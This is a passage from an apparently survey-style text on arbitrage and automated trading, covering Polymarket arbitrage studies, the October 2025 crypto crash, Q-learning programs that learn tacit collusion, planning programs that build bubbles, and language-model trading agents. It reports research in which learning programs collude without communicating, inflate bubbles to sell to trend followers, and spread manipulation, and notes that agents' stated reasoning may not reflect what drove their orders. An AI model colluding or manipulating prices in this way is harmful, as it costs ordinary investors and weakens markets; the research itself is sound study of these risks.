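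Traders made an estimated $39.6 million from arbitrage. About $29 million came from price mismatches between different outcomes of the same event, and $10.6 million from mismatches between YES and NO shares in the same outcome. Mismatches between connected markets yielded only about $95,000. The most successful account made $2 million from 4,049 transactions, which suggests it was run by a bot.

Gebele, Mutzel and Matthes (2026) used a stricter count in *Executable Arbitrage and Market Efficiency in Prediction Markets* and found a far smaller figure for the same twelve months, $291,424. They counted a trade only if the trader bought a complete set of outcomes within ten minutes or used Polymarket's conversion tool within about ten seconds of buying the shares. Saguillo and colleagues had allowed up to about an hour and had let traders leave out unlikely outcomes. Gebele and colleagues also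 excluded arbitrage between YES and NO shares in the same outcome, because Polymarket keeps both in a single order book. When they checked 308 million messages from a week in May 2026, they found only 20 differences between the YES and NO sides, all of which looked like errors in the data feed.

The larger total probably includes many ordinary bets that happened to form a matching set, while the smaller one excludes traders who assembled their sets slowly or left out a candidate with almost no chance of winning. Neither figure by itself is a reliable estimate of the profit from arbitrage on Polymarket.

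The conversion tool provides better evidence of what arbitrage needs to work. In a race between A, B and C, a NO share in A plus a NO share in B pays $1 if A or B wins and $2 if C wins, the same as $1 in cash plus a YES share in C. Polymarket lets traders exchange the NO shares for the cash and the YES share immediately, but not the other way round. In records from April and May 2026, Gebele and colleagues found 36 price mismatches that traders could correct with the tool and 2,098 in the opposite direction, where they generally had to wait for the result. The two kinds were about equally common on Polymarket's earlier trading system, which had no such tool. Both eventually yield a certain profit, so the difference fits Shleifer and Vishny's argument that arbitrage depends on how long it ties up capital.

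The profit on a typical conversion fell from about $1 in the first half of 2024 to about 8 cents by early 2026, probably because more traders were competing. Small order books also limit what anyone can earn. In *Arbitrage Analysis in Polymarket NBA Markets*, Cheng, Yang and Zou (2026) followed the markets for 173 basketball games in February and March 2026. They found 290 mismatches between connected markets, with a typical return of about 1%. In three-quarters of these, a trader could buy only about 15 pairs of shares on average, for a total profit of roughly 15 cents.

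### Scripts or learning programs?

Most of this arbitrage doesn't require machine learning, because a short script can add up three prices or apply the constant-product formula. The public records show what a bot did but not how its owner developed it. Even Wu and Öz, who examined the internal steps of sampled transactions, could tell only whether a bot had chosen its trade in advance, and a person can program either kind of bot. The profits in these studies are therefore evidence about automated trading in general and don't show whether AI contributed.

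The evidence on programs known to learn is much less impressive so far. *Cooperative Multi-Agent Market Making on Prediction-Market Order Books* (Lejmi, 2026) used reinforcement learning to train market makers on records from 417 Polymarket markets. None made a profit on average in markets outside their training data, although some lost less than the standard version. *Prediction Arena* (2026) gives language-model agents real money to trade on Polymarket and its rival Kalshi, but these agents bet on events and do not specialise in arbitrage.

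Language models may be most useful for spotting that two differently worded questions are connected. Saguillo and colleagues used a small model that made many mistakes, and current models would probably do better. However, traders had made very little money from the connected markets that the study confirmed.

### Why the gaps stayed open in October 2025

On 10 October 2025 the US government announced new tariffs on Chinese goods, and crypto prices collapsed. According to *Explainable Patterns in Cryptocurrency Microstructure* (2026), exchanges liquidated more than $19 billion of leveraged positions within 24 hours. An exchange liquidates a position by automatically closing it when losses have used up most of the trader's collateral. These forced sales lowered prices and caused more liquidations, as in the margin spirals of 1998 and 2007.

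Prices also diverged between exchanges. USDe, a token with a target price of one dollar, briefly sold for about 65 cents on Binance, the largest crypto exchange, while it stayed close to a dollar in some other markets. Anyone who could buy at 65 cents and sell near a dollar would have made more than 50%.

Plenty of bots were working that day. *Signals and Spoils* (2026) examined the day's liquidations at Aave, a lending program that runs on several blockchains. In a liquidation, a bot repays a borrower's loan and takes the collateral at a discount. Bots carried out 886 liquidations on one network alone.

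But a bot cannot trade atomically between two separate exchanges. Suppose an arbitrageur has $650,000 at the exchange where the token costs 65 cents and a million tokens at one where it costs a dollar. Buying a million tokens at the first and selling a million at the second makes a profit of $350,000, but leaves the arbitrageur with no cash at the first and no tokens at the second. To repeat the trade, the arbitrageur has to move cash to the first exchange and tokens to the second, and in a crash withdrawals may be slow or suspended. If forced sales exceed the cash that arbitrageurs already hold at the cheaper exchange, the price gap can stay open however quickly their programs react.

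Liquidity was also lower than usual. *Slippage-at-Risk (SaR)* (2026) measured the standing orders within 1% of the current price on Hyperliquid, a large exchange for crypto futures. They fell from $1.12 billion on the morning of 9 October to $742 million the next morning and $284 million that evening, when the crash began. An arbitrageur who bought a token cheaply elsewhere and hedged it on Hyperliquid would have moved the price much more than the day before. *Where does the criticality live?* (2026) tested prices for early warnings of the crash and found none.

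Leverage may also have driven arbitrageurs out. Someone who buys a token on one exchange and sells futures on another has offsetting positions, but each exchange holds only one of them and can liquidate it without regard to the other. Some exchanges also close profitable positions when traders on the losing side cannot pay, which would leave the arbitrageur with an unhedged token in a falling market. If an exchange values collateral at its own local price, a gap between that price and prices elsewhere causes more liquidations, which widen the gap.

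All of these obstacles probably contributed. Ranking them would require records of withdrawals and account balances, which exchanges, unlike blockchains, keep private.

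## Trading programs that learn by trial and error, 2020 to 2026

Market records rarely show whether a trading program learned its strategy or followed fixed rules. Economists have therefore studied how learning affects prices by letting learning programs trade in simulated markets. Most of this research uses Q-learning, a simple form of reinforcement learning.

### How Q-learning works

A Q-learning program keeps a table with a row for every situation, or state, that it can distinguish and a column for every action it can take. Each cell holds an estimate, Q, of the total profit from taking that action now and the best-looking action in every later period. After each trade, the program updates the one cell it has just used:

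new Q = (1 − α) × old Q + α × (profit + ρ × highest Q in the next state).

The learning rate, α, is the weight on the latest experience. The discount factor, ρ, makes future profit count for slightly less than profit today.

Suppose a program can place a large order or a small one, and its estimates are $100 for the large order and $99 for the small one. α is 0.1 and ρ is 0.95. The program places the large order and loses $15 because the price happens to move against it. If the highest estimate in the next state is $100, the new estimate for the large order is

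0.9 × 100 + 0.1 × (−15 + 0.95 × 100) = $98.

The program now ranks the small order higher. A profit of $5 would have left the estimate at $100, and a profit of $25 would have raised it to $102.

The program sometimes picks an action at random, which is called exploring. If it always chose the action with the highest estimate, it might never discover that another was better. Researchers usually make it explore a lot at first and gradually less as training goes on.

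A low learning rate (α) gives the program a long memory. The weight of an old result halves about every seven updates of its cell if α is 0.1, and about every 69 if α is 0.01. A long memory averages out good and bad luck, but the program needs far more trades to learn.

### From product prices to asset prices

Researchers first asked whether such programs would collude when pricing ordinary products. In *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion* (2020), Emilio Calvano and colleagues had Q-learning programs set prices as rival sellers. According to *AI-Powered Trading, Algorithmic Collusion, and Price Efficiency* (Dou, Goldstein and Ji, 2025), the sellers earned more than they would have under competition because each program learned to punish a rival that cut its price. Waltman and Kaymak had already found in 2008 that Q-learning firms in Cournot's model, the one behind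 the two-venue example, typically earn more than competitive firms but less than a perfect cartel. Assad and colleagues later found signs of such collusion in prices at German petrol stations.

Collusion should be harder in a financial market. A petrol station owner can read a rival's price from the road, but a trader usually sees only the market price, which also depends on everyone else's orders. Dou and colleagues built a simulated market to test whether this prevents collusion.

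In each period, the participants trade a new asset that pays out when the period ends, like an option about to expire. The payoff has an average of 1 and a standard deviation of 1.

- Two speculators know the payoff in advance.
- Noise traders place random orders.
- Other investors ignore the news. They sell 500 units for every 1 by which the price exceeds the average payoff, and buy in the same way when it is below.
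- A market maker sets the price, mainly to avoid being left with a large position and partly to keep the price close to the payoff.

With these numbers, each unit that speculators or noise traders buy raises the price by about 0.002. If the eventual payoff is 2, the price without speculators is about 1, and the speculators' buying narrows the gap between price and payoff. The mathematics is the same as in the running example, with the payoff in place of the second price. Two competing speculators leave a third of the gap open, and two acting as a cartel leave half.

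Dou and colleagues replaced the speculators with Q-learning programs. A program's state is the last price, the last payoff and the current payoff. With 31 price levels, ten possible payoffs and 15 order sizes, its Q-table has 46,500 cells. A program can't see the other program's orders or send it a message. The researchers ran each experiment 1,000 times and ended each run only when neither program had changed its strategy for a million periods.

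They measured collusion on a scale where 0 is the profit of competing speculators and 1 is the profit of a perfect cartel. When noise traders' orders were small, the programs averaged about 0.75. The next table applies this score to the running example, assuming that the programs hold back by the same fraction in every period.

| Two traders facing a $1 gap | Units traded together | Gap left | Joint profit |
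|---|---|---|---|
| Competitors | 33.3 | 33¢ | $11.11 |
| Learning programs (score of 0.75) | 29.2 | 42¢ | $12.15 |
| Perfect cartel | 25.0 | 50¢ | $12.50 |

The programs profit by leaving part of the mismatch uncorrected. They trade less on the news, so prices move less. The market therefore looks more stable when judged by its volatility, but Dou and colleagues find that prices carry less information and the market is less liquid.

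The damage is modest when there are only two traders, because even a perfect cartel earns only 12.5% more than two competitors. In the simulations, each program earned about 54 per period, compared with about 49 under competition. The investors who ignored the news lost about 108 per period to the two programs, but they would have lost about 98 to two competing speculators.

### Punishment set off by the price

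The running example shows how two traders could sustain this without an agreement. If both hold back as a cartel would, each trades 12.5 units and earns $6.25. Either one could earn $7.03 by trading 18.75 units instead, which would leave the other with $4.69. But the gap would then finish at 37.5 cents instead of 50, and the other trader would see this.

Suppose both traders respond to a gap that small by competing for the next two rounds, earning $5.56 a round instead of $6.25. The cheat gains 78 cents but then gives up $1.39. A single round of punishment would cost only 69 cents, too little to deter cheating. Green and Porter described this kind of price-trigger strategy in 1984, for firms that can see the market price but not each other's output.

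The strategy fails if the price doesn't reliably show what the other trader did. When noise traders' orders regularly move the gap by 20 cents, a gap of 37.5 cents is weak evidence of cheating. Dou and colleagues prove that even fully rational speculators can't collude in this way if there is too much noise. They also can't collude this way if too few investors ignore the news, because the market maker then concentrates on working out the payoff from the orders it receives. Speculators have to trade very cautiously to keep their information to themselves, so the price mostly reflects noise.

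Q-learning programs don't reason about cheating at all. They reach the same pattern in stages:

1. At first, both programs trade mostly at random. Against a random rival, large orders on the news earn the most, so their estimates rise.
2. As exploration fades, both programs place large orders and the price moves a long way. Profits drop to the competitive level, and so do the estimates for large orders after a big price move.
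3. A large order placed after a modest price move now leads to a big move and then to those poor profits. Its estimate sinks below that of a small order, which has barely changed because the program has rarely used it.
4. Both programs switch to small orders after modest price moves. They earn more, which raises those estimates further. After a big move, large orders still look best, and this works as the punishment.

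To check this explanation, Dou and colleagues let the programs finish learning and then disturbed the price with an unexpected order from noise traders. When the disturbance was about 0.25% of a program's usual order, the programs did not react. When it was 2.5%, 11.5% or 15%, both traded more aggressively in the next period, by about the same amount in each case, and were still slightly more aggressive than usual in the period after. A trigger would produce this pattern, because the response depends on whether the price crosses a threshold and hardly at all on how far past it the price goes.

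The researchers also made one program place a larger order than it had learned to. That program earned more that period at the other's expense, but in the next period both traded aggressively and earned less than usual. When the researchers removed the last price from the programs' tables, so that neither could react to it, the collusion disappeared.

An obvious objection is that the training takes too long. The programs needed between 20 million and 50 billion periods to settle. At one period a second during American trading hours, that is between about three and 8,500 years. At one period a millisecond, it is between one day and eight and a half years, but the programs must also find out what each asset was worth before the next trade, and for most real assets that takes longer. Firms can train a program faster in a simulator, but it would then learn to cooperate with simulated rivals,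 and real ones might behave differently.

Yang (2025), discussing the paper at a workshop, said it was about what programs do once their learning has stabilised. The experiment almost guarantees that learning will stabilise, because the programs gradually stop exploring and the market's rules never change. Galla and Farmer's players faced more complicated games and often never settled. A real market might change many times before two programs learned to cooperate in it.

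Another objection is that a lookup table is primitive compared with the neural networks a modern trading firm would use. Dou and colleagues answer that they kept the tables small to make collusion harder to learn. When they gave the programs a longer history of prices and orders, punishment strategies became more effective and profits rose. This counts against the idea that only crude programs collude by punishment, although neural networks might not learn the way larger tables do.

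### Bad luck that the programs never correct

Punishment strategies don't work in a very noisy market, but Dou and colleagues found that the programs still earned more than traders who competed would. The earlier example shows why. One unlucky loss lowered the program's estimate for the large order from $100 to $98. The program then switched to the small order, so it stopped getting the results that would have shown the estimate was too low.

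Good luck has no such lasting effect. If a lucky profit had raised the estimate to $102, the program would have kept placing large orders, and ordinary results would have brought the estimate back down. The program therefore corrects estimates that are too high but tends to leave those that are too low. This affects large orders most, because the same price move costs more on a larger order. An unfavourable move of 50 cents costs $8.50 on 17 units and $6 on 12.

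The program ends up behaving as if it disliked risk, although its only goal is to earn as much as possible. If all the programs in a market abandon large orders for this reason, each profits from the others doing the same. Dou and colleagues call this "artificial stupidity", and the price-trigger kind "artificial intelligence".

They repeated the test, forcing one program to place a larger order. As before, it earned more and its rival lost. But this time the rival didn't retaliate. The first program went straight back to its usual small order, even though the larger one had just paid better, because one good result wasn't enough to overturn what it had learned.

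Collusion is strongest when noise is very low or very high. As noise increases from a low level, prices reveal cheating less reliably and the programs' profits fall. Beyond a certain point, bad luck discourages more and more large orders, and profits rise again. In the noisier market each program still earned about 54, but the source of the profits changed, with 20 of the combined 108 now coming from noise traders and 88 from the investors who ignored the news.

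The results depend on the programs' settings. In the noisy market, the collusion score was 0.8 to 0.9 at the highest learning rate tested and 0.1 to 0.2 at the lowest. A lower learning rate gives a program a longer memory, so a single very bad result carries less weight. In the quiet market, the score ranged from 0.2 to 0.8 and was highest when the learning rate suited how quickly exploration faded. Every combination of settings produced some collusion, but several produced very little.

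### Better rivals and more of them

If bad luck causes the collusion, a firm could profit by using a program that learns more accurately. Dou and colleagues tested pairs of programs with different learning rates in the noisy market. In the table, a score of 1 is an equal share of the cartel's profit.

| Learning rates | First program's score | Second program's score |
|---|---|---|
| Both 0.1 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
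| First 0.001, second 0.1 | 1.2 | 0.1 |
| Both 0.001 | 0.2 | 0.2 |

A firm earns more by choosing a learning rate of 0.001, whatever rate its rival uses. If both firms reason this way, they both choose 0.001 (the last row), and most of the collusion disappears.

Dou and colleagues doubt this would happen. When they let the programs learn their own learning rates, the programs settled on high rates, which kept all their profits up. This is less convincing for real firms, whose engineers compare algorithms and would see that a more accurate one earns more. A better reason to expect the problem to last is that slow learning requires enormous amounts of data from a market that stays the same. Firms may be stuck with fast learning because they can't collect enough.

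A program could also avoid the bias by calculating what the orders it did not place would have earned and updating the cells for those orders too. Dou and colleagues did not allow this because the program would need an accurate model of the market. That is a serious difficulty for a trader large enough to move prices, but a small trader needs little more than the price.

Most of these experiments involve only two programs. When Dou and colleagues gradually raised the number to nine, price-trigger collusion weakened from four programs onwards, while the collusion that comes from bad luck became stronger relative to competition. At both levels of noise, however, the price moved closer to the payoff as the number of programs grew. This is possible because the competitive standard also becomes stricter with more programs. In the running example, nine competitors would leave 10 cents of the gap.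 Nine programs could therefore leave 25 cents, which is well short of that standard but still better than the 42 cents left by two programs.

All the programs in an experiment start learning together, and none joins later. Suppose two arbitrageurs in the running example have settled into a perfect cartel, trading 25 units between them and leaving a gap of 50 cents. A third who understands the situation does best by trading 12.5 units, which reduces the gap to 25 cents, the same as three competitors would have left. If the first two retaliate by trading more, they narrow the gap further.

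New entrants can therefore do much to limit collusion, provided that they know as much as the existing traders. Finding out what an asset is worth costs money, as Grossman and Stiglitz emphasised, but collusion makes the expense easier to recover. Collusion seems most likely to last where only a few firms have the necessary data or speed. The London races described earlier, which six firms dominated, suggest that such markets exist.

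### Market makers that learn

The speculators in these experiments trade against a market maker with no market power. Dou and colleagues report similar results when the market maker is also a Q-learning program. In *Algorithmic Pricing and Liquidity in Securities Markets* (2023), Colliard, Foucault and Lovo studied the opposite case, where the market makers are the programs with market power. According to Banerjee and Szydlowski's *Trading against Algorithms* (2025), a learning market maker adapts to the risk of trading with better-informed people, as a human one does, but charges more than the competitive price.

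In the toxic arbitrage calculation above, a competitive market maker earned a half-spread of qJ on each ordinary trade, just enough to cover its losses to faster traders. A learning market maker adds a margin to that half-spread, which also makes small price mismatches unprofitable to close. If the half-spread rises from one cent to three in both venues, an arbitrageur who buys in one and sells in the other pays six cents instead of two, so any gap of less than six cents stays open.

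Speculators that learn can leave prices uncorrected by trading too little, and market makers that learn can do the same by charging too much for trades. Ordinary investors would notice the market makers' margin in what they pay for every trade. The speculators' restraint is much harder to see, because outsiders don't know how much they would have traded under competition.

### Programs that plan ahead

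In the work described so far, collusion makes prices respond too slowly to news. *Financial Market Fragility in the Era of AI Planning*, a second paper by the same three economists (presented by Dou, 2026), describes a market in which learning programs make prices respond too much. The market contains a few informed speculators, positive-feedback traders, and arbitrageurs with limited ability to trade against a mismatch.

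The speculators are again reinforcement-learning programs, but these have a planning component that predicts how an action today will change later opportunities. In *AI Trading in Financial Markets*, a paper for a European Central Bank forum, Goldstein contrasts them with the "reactive" programs of the first study, which only adjust to past results. When an asset's value rises, the planning programs buy together and push the price well above the new value. Positive-feedback traders buy as the price rises. The programs then sell to them, and the price falls back to the asset's value. The programs can also do the reverse, driving a price too low and then buying back.

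In the 1990 feedback model, many small speculators buy ahead of trend followers because each expects the price to rise. Here, a few large speculators cause the rise themselves and have to coordinate both their buying and their selling.

The plan depends on how strongly positive-feedback traders respond. Suppose an asset is worth $100 throughout, each unit traded moves the price by one cent, and all units trade at the resulting price. The programs buy 500 units in the first period. In the second, positive-feedback traders respond once to the rise. In the third, the programs sell all 500 units.

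| Units that positive-feedback traders buy per $1 rise | Price after programs buy | Price after the others follow | Price after programs sell | Programs' profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $105.00 | $105.00 | $100.00 | −$2,500 |
| 50 | $105.00 | $107.50 | $102.50 | −$1,250 |
| 100 | $105.00 | $110.00 | $105.00 | 0 |
| 150 | $105.00 | $112.50 | $107.50 | +$1,250 |

With these rules, the programs profit only if other traders push the price up by more than the programs' own buying did. The threshold would be lower if orders filled one unit at a time, or if real good news supported part of the rise. But someone still has to buy from the programs at a high price, and without enough positive-feedback traders nobody will. This agrees with Dou's description, in which the programs settle on destabilising strategies when feedback trading is strong.

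Coordinating such a plan is harder than holding back, and Dou identifies two obstacles. The first is time inconsistency, meaning that a plan everyone would accept at the start later stops being in their interest. Suppose two programs each hold 500 units and the price has reached $120. If neither sells today, trend followers will push the price up another $4 tomorrow.

- If both wait and sell tomorrow, the price falls by $10 from $124, and each gets $114 a unit.
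- If one sells today, it gets $115. The rise stops, and the other gets $110 tomorrow.
- If both sell today, each gets $110.

Both traders do better by waiting than by selling together today, but each can gain a dollar a unit by selling before the other. The incentive to sell first is strongest when the bubble is large, so the plan to wait is most likely to fail just before it would pay off.

The second obstacle is that the other programs cannot easily punish one that spoils the plan early. A price collapse would hurt a program that still held a large position, but if no large bubble forms, there is no inflated price to collapse.

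The programs get round these obstacles with what Dou calls compounded price-trigger rules. Goldstein explains that these resemble the triggers in the first study but are more elaborate, because they must sustain a whole path of prices. In one possible arrangement, an early fall in the price would make every program sell at once, and a failed bubble would end cooperation in the next one. Programs in the simulations found rules of this type through training, without communicating. Slides for a talk by Goldstein (2026) describe the result as a bubble followed by a "crash-like reversal".

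An outside arbitrageur with plenty of money could weaken this strategy by recognising the inflated price and selling until it returned to value, which is presumably why the model limits what arbitrageurs can do. But a trader who recognises a bubble may not trade against it. Abreu and Brunnermeier's arbitrageurs stayed invested in a bubble they recognised, and an outsider who bought in and did the same here would make the bubble bigger.

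Together, the two studies suggest that more capable programs may be worse for stability. The reactive programs keep prices steady but slightly wrong, while the planning programs cause the volatility that arbitrage is supposed to remove. Both are instructed to earn as much as possible, and the outcome depends on how far ahead they can plan and whom they trade against.

### A learner that amplifies news

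A learning program can also make prices more volatile without colluding with anyone. Banerjee and Szydlowski put one large Q-learning trader among rational investors who understand how it works. (It could also stand for many programs that always trade alike.) The program's Q is now a single number, its estimate of how much better it is to buy than to sell. After each period,

new Q = (1 − α) × old Q + 2α × return,

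where the return is what a buyer earned after paying interest. The 2 appears because a dollar gained by buying is also a dollar lost by selling, so the program adjusts both estimates, including the one for the action it did not take.

Good news about the asset raises its return, which raises Q. The program buys more, and this pushes the price above the level that the news alone would justify. At the higher price future returns are lower, so Q gradually falls and part of the price rise reverses. The volatility of the price is

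(volatility without the program)/(1 − 2αk),

where k is how much the price rises when Q rises by 1. If k is 2, a learning rate of 0.05 increases volatility by a quarter, and a rate of 0.2 multiplies it by five. At 0.25 the formula breaks down, because each rise in the price would create enough new demand to justify another. In the full model k itself changes with the learning rate and with Q, so these numbers show the direction of the effect and not its likely size.

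The amplification is strongest when Q is near zero and the program is undecided. With a learning rate of 0.1 and moderate responsiveness, an extra dollar of return raises the program's holding by about 0.1 units if Q starts at zero. If Q starts at 5, the same dollar adds only about 0.004 units, because the program already holds nearly its limit of one unit.

This instability can arise without anyone being deceived, but only if the program learns quickly or is large relative to the market. Banerjee and Szydlowski assume that rational investors know the program's settings, and show that in their model investors who didn't know the settings could infer them from prices almost immediately. Real investors could not do this so easily, so they would be less able to anticipate what the program will do next.

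The program may still be good for other investors. In one version of the model, many of them sell the asset to insure against risks they hold outside the market. Their selling lowers its price, which makes buying profitable, so the program learns to buy. The sellers then get a better price, although investors who would have bought anyway face competition. On average, the program makes money and investors are better off, even though prices are more volatile.

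This result separates profit from price stability, which Friedman's argument linked. The program profits by buying from people who need to sell, as his good speculators do, yet it makes the price less stable. When investors don't need to trade to insure against risks, the program loses money to them on average and still amplifies the price's reaction to news. Its profits depend on what other investors need, so they are a poor guide to its effect on volatility.

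### Agents that never meet

*Agentic AI in Automated Markets* (Aldridge, Belleau-Bhowmik and colleagues, October 2026) bears on which learning traders are dangerous, though it may not settle the question. The researchers trained three kinds of program, all using neural networks instead of lookup tables, on hourly prices of three cryptocurrencies between March 2024 and February 2026. They rewarded an "arbitrageur" for steady profits, a "manipulator" for trading a lot, and a "herd-follower" for following recent price trends.

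The herd-follower had the most frequent periods of stress, but they were short, while the manipulator's were the rarest and longest. The arbitrageur had the steadiest risk-adjusted returns, although its raw returns varied the most from hour to hour. According to the study, these results support rules that target particular kinds of behaviour instead of limiting volatility in general.

But the programs never interact. The researchers trained each one separately on past prices, which its orders could not change, and "stress" means hours in which the program itself lost more than 2%. The results therefore describe how each strategy would have fared in an existing market. They can't show whether a herd-follower causes crashes or an arbitrageur prevents them.

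The arbitrageur also doesn't perform arbitrage in any of the senses used so far. It can only be out of the market, half invested or fully invested in one coin, so it can't sell short or trade one price against another. On two of the three coins, one of the training methods produced an arbitrageur that never invested, which the study treats as a failure of training. The findings come from a single training run per setting, and the study presents them as a reason for further tests. It suggests that future work put all three kinds of program in one simulated order book, where they would affect one another's prices.

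### Would the same thing happen in a real market?

Goldstein argues that results from simulated markets are "quite credible" as a guide to real ones. Economists who run experiments on people worry that their subjects may behave differently in a laboratory than in the real world because they know they are being studied. Goldstein writes that this is unlikely to affect trading algorithms because "they do not know the difference between the two".

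A Q-learning program that trades using a table of 46,500 numbers isn't influenced by a wish to please the experimenter or by the fact that the money is imaginary. If a firm ran the same program in a market with the same rules, rivals and amount of noise, the program should learn the same thing.

But a real market would differ in all these ways. In Dou and colleagues' experiments, collusion disappeared when the programs could no longer see the last price, and it almost disappeared in the noisy market when the programs learned more slowly. Their behaviour changed although they could not tell that the researchers had changed anything. Even moving from one set of real data to another can make a program fail. Lejmi's market makers learned on one set of Polymarket markets and on average made no profit in others.

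The programs tested may also differ from those used in real markets. Goldstein notes that researchers have no data on which market participants use which algorithms, and Dou and colleagues acknowledge that the programs now in use may not rely on Q-learning. They describe their results as qualitative and as a proof of concept. The experiments show that programs can learn to collude without an agreement, which matters because competition law usually targets agreements. They don't show how often this happens or how much of any real mismatch it explains.

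Researchers could test some of the predictions with records that identify traders, such as the London exchange messages. If a few learning programs were using price triggers, they should all trade more aggressively just after an unusually large price move, even one caused by noise traders, and then become cautious again. If bad luck had made them cautious, they should not respond this way, and a newcomer with a better algorithm should quickly take most of the profit. Ordinary risk limits and changes in volatility could produce similar patterns, so researchers would also need to know which traders were learning programs.

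## Trading agents built on language models, 2023 to 2026

A Q-learning program starts with no knowledge of finance and may need millions of trades to learn to buy on good news, whereas a language model has already been trained on a vast amount of writing about markets. Lopez-Lira (2025), in *Can Large Language Models Trade?*, cites his own 2023 work with Yuehua Tang, in which ChatGPT predicted share price movements from news headlines better than older methods of measuring sentiment. In one example, the news was that the insurer Cigna had given up its pursuit of its rival Humana. Without any practice trades, ChatGPT classified this as bad for Humana's shares, because a takeover might have paid their owners a premium.

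By 2024 developers were combining several language models into something like a trading firm. *TradingAgents* (Xiao, Sun and colleagues, 2024) describes a system in which some agents analyse company fundamentals, market sentiment and price charts. A "bull" and a "bear" researcher assess market conditions, traders decide what to buy, and a risk team watches the positions. Xiao and colleagues report better returns than simpler methods, but these are one firm's results and don't show what many such agents would do to prices.

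### From prompt to order

Lopez-Lira gives a complete example of one decision. The agent has a standing instruction, the system prompt, which reads "You are a speculator who tries to profit from market inefficiencies." In each round it also receives market data:

- The last price was $29. The best standing offers are to buy at $28 and to sell at $29.
- The share pays an average dividend of $1.40 a round, and cash earns 5%.
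- The agent has 10,000 shares and $988,500 available to spend. It can't borrow or sell short.

The model replies in a fixed format with an estimate of value, a price forecast, its orders and its reasons. Here it divides $1.40 by 0.05 to get a value of $28, forecasts that the price will stay near $29, and offers to sell 1,000 shares at $29.50. Ordinary software then checks that the rules allow the order and passes it to the market.

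The valuation is right, but the order does almost nothing to correct the price. Other traders are already offering 4,400 shares at $29 and 1,000 at $29.50, so buyers would have to take 5,400 shares before reaching this offer. An offer at $28.50 would have undercut the others and still been above what the shares were worth.

Unlike a Q-learning program, which maximises a number, a language-model agent pursues whatever its instructions describe. Lopez-Lira found that agents kept to their assigned strategies even when they lost money. Friedman's selection argument then holds only if the owner notices the losses and changes the prompt or shuts the agent down. Small traits of the model can also matter. In simulations by Vidler and a co-author, even a slight reluctance to trade stopped trading completely.

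### Markets made up of these agents

Lopez-Lira put eight agents, all using GPT-4o, into a market for a share worth $28. Two had default instructions, two were optimists, two were market makers and two were speculators. When the price started at $14, it rose towards $28, but when it started at $56, it was still far above $28 after 15 rounds.

This may be because the agents included two optimists and no pessimists. The result may also vary from run to run. In the worked example above, the price history starts at $56 and drops to $28 in a single round.

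In slides from November 2025, Lopez-Lira describes a version in which agents could send each other messages. The share price started at $28. Two "influencers" praised the share and four agents instructed to follow the crowd bought it, while a contrarian's warning had no effect. When the price reached $30.80, the influencers called the share overvalued and the price fell back. Two value investors sold near the top, so they made money from the bubble without preventing it. The prompts had assigned all these roles, so the experiment shows that manipulation can spread among agents built to follow others, but not that agents would behave this way unprompted.

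Two studies suggest that many agents built on language models would not produce bubbles or herd. Henning, Ojha and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Trading*, tested language models in a classic experiment in which human traders often produce bubbles and crashes. The models generally took a "textbook-rational" approach, pricing the asset near its value, and varied less in strategy than people do. Hansen and Lee (2025), in *Financial Stability Implications of Generative AI*, repeated well-known herding experiments with AI agents and found that they relied mainly on their private information, though explicit guidance could induce them to herd.

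Ouyang and Sui (2026), in *Dissecting AI Trading*, ran the bubble experiment with 14 models and found that the answer depends heavily on the model. In each market, 20 agents used the same model, and each started with 100 units of cash and four shares. A share paid 0.4 or 1.0 each period with equal probability, and cash earned 5%, so a share was worth 0.7/0.05 = 14. After 20 periods the experimenters bought back every share for 14. They stated this value in the prompt and told the agents to maximise their final wealth. The agents could not borrow or sell short.

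For half of the models, the table shows the typical distance between the price and 14, measured as the square root of the average squared error. In the mixed markets, 12 agents used the named model and 12 used another.

| Model | All agents use it | Half of them use it |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | 10.7 | 10.0 |
| GPT-4o mini | 10.3 | 7.3 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 7.0 | 5.7 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 4.3 | 1.6 |
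| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 0.5 | 1.9 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.2 | 2.9 |
| DeepSeek V3 | Less than 0.1 | 1.4 |

Six of the 14 models kept the price within about 0.6 of value when each was the only model in the market, so sensible pricing in one study need not contradict bubbles in another. Even successive versions of one model, Llama 3.1 and 3.3, gave opposite results. All 14 models date from 2024 or 2025, so these figures are a poor guide to how the models of late 2026 would trade.

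The average price across all the markets rose above 14 in the early periods and later fell back. The agents contributed to this rise by expecting trends to continue. After a 10% price rise, they raised their forecast of the return over the next ten periods by about four to six percentage points. They also acted on their forecasts more consistently than human investors do, which made the bad forecasts more harmful.

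When the share was overpriced, the agents' written reasoning referred more often to riding the bubble and selling to later buyers. Some agents apparently recognised the overpricing and bought anyway, like the arbitrageurs in Abreu and Brunnermeier's model. Their written reasoning is imperfect evidence of this, because the reasons a language model states may not be what produced its order. *Decorrelating the Advice Layer* (Kohli, 2026) cites research that found trading agents' stated reasoning unreliable in this way.

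The rules also made overpricing hard to correct. An agent that thought the share too expensive could only sell its four shares, while every agent's cash kept growing. An agent that never traded would have finished with about 360 units of cash and four shares still worth only 56. Buyers could therefore pay more and more while the sceptics ran out of shares to sell.

The most accurate markets may have had hardly any trading, and therefore very little liquidity. With DeepSeek V3 and Llama 3.3, portfolio values did not differ measurably between agents within a period, which suggests that the agents all kept the shares they started with. When no orders matched, the reported price was the midpoint between the highest bid and the lowest offer.

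### Changing the mix and the instructions

Mixing models reduced the worst pricing errors but introduced new ones. The price was much closer to value in markets with both DeepSeek V3 and GPT-4o mini than in markets with GPT-4o mini alone. But for eight of the 14 models, the error was larger in mixed markets than when the model traded only with copies of itself. Some pairings were about as bad as the worse model on its own, so adding sound agents does not reliably correct mispricing.

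Ouyang and Sui also added a sentence or two to every agent's prompt to encourage or discourage one habit at a time. They report a figure of 16.96 when nothing was added.

| Habit | Encouraged | Discouraged |
|---|---|---|
| Buying to resell to later buyers | 22.02 | 15.44 |
| Following price trends | 22.28 | 15.44 |
| Believing in a new era | 22.53 | 14.91 |
| Extrapolating past prices | 20.15 | 14.73 |
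| Fear of losses | 14.09 | 16.80 |

The paper describes these figures as scores for the agents' reasoning, but they are almost certainly average prices, because the reasoning scores only run from 0 to 1. If so, discouraging extrapolation removed three-quarters of the overpricing, while encouraging a second bias, fear of losses, removed nearly all of it.

Ouyang and Sui suggest that regulators could require stabilising instructions in the prompts of commercial trading agents. But agents can easily follow an instruction to concentrate on fundamental value when the prompt also states that value. In a real market nobody knows it for certain, and an agent with a confident but wrong estimate would trade against correct prices. The experiment also shows that a few words given to every agent can raise the average price by a third. A company could accidentally have the same effect by updating one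 prompt for millions of customers.

### A run on a fund

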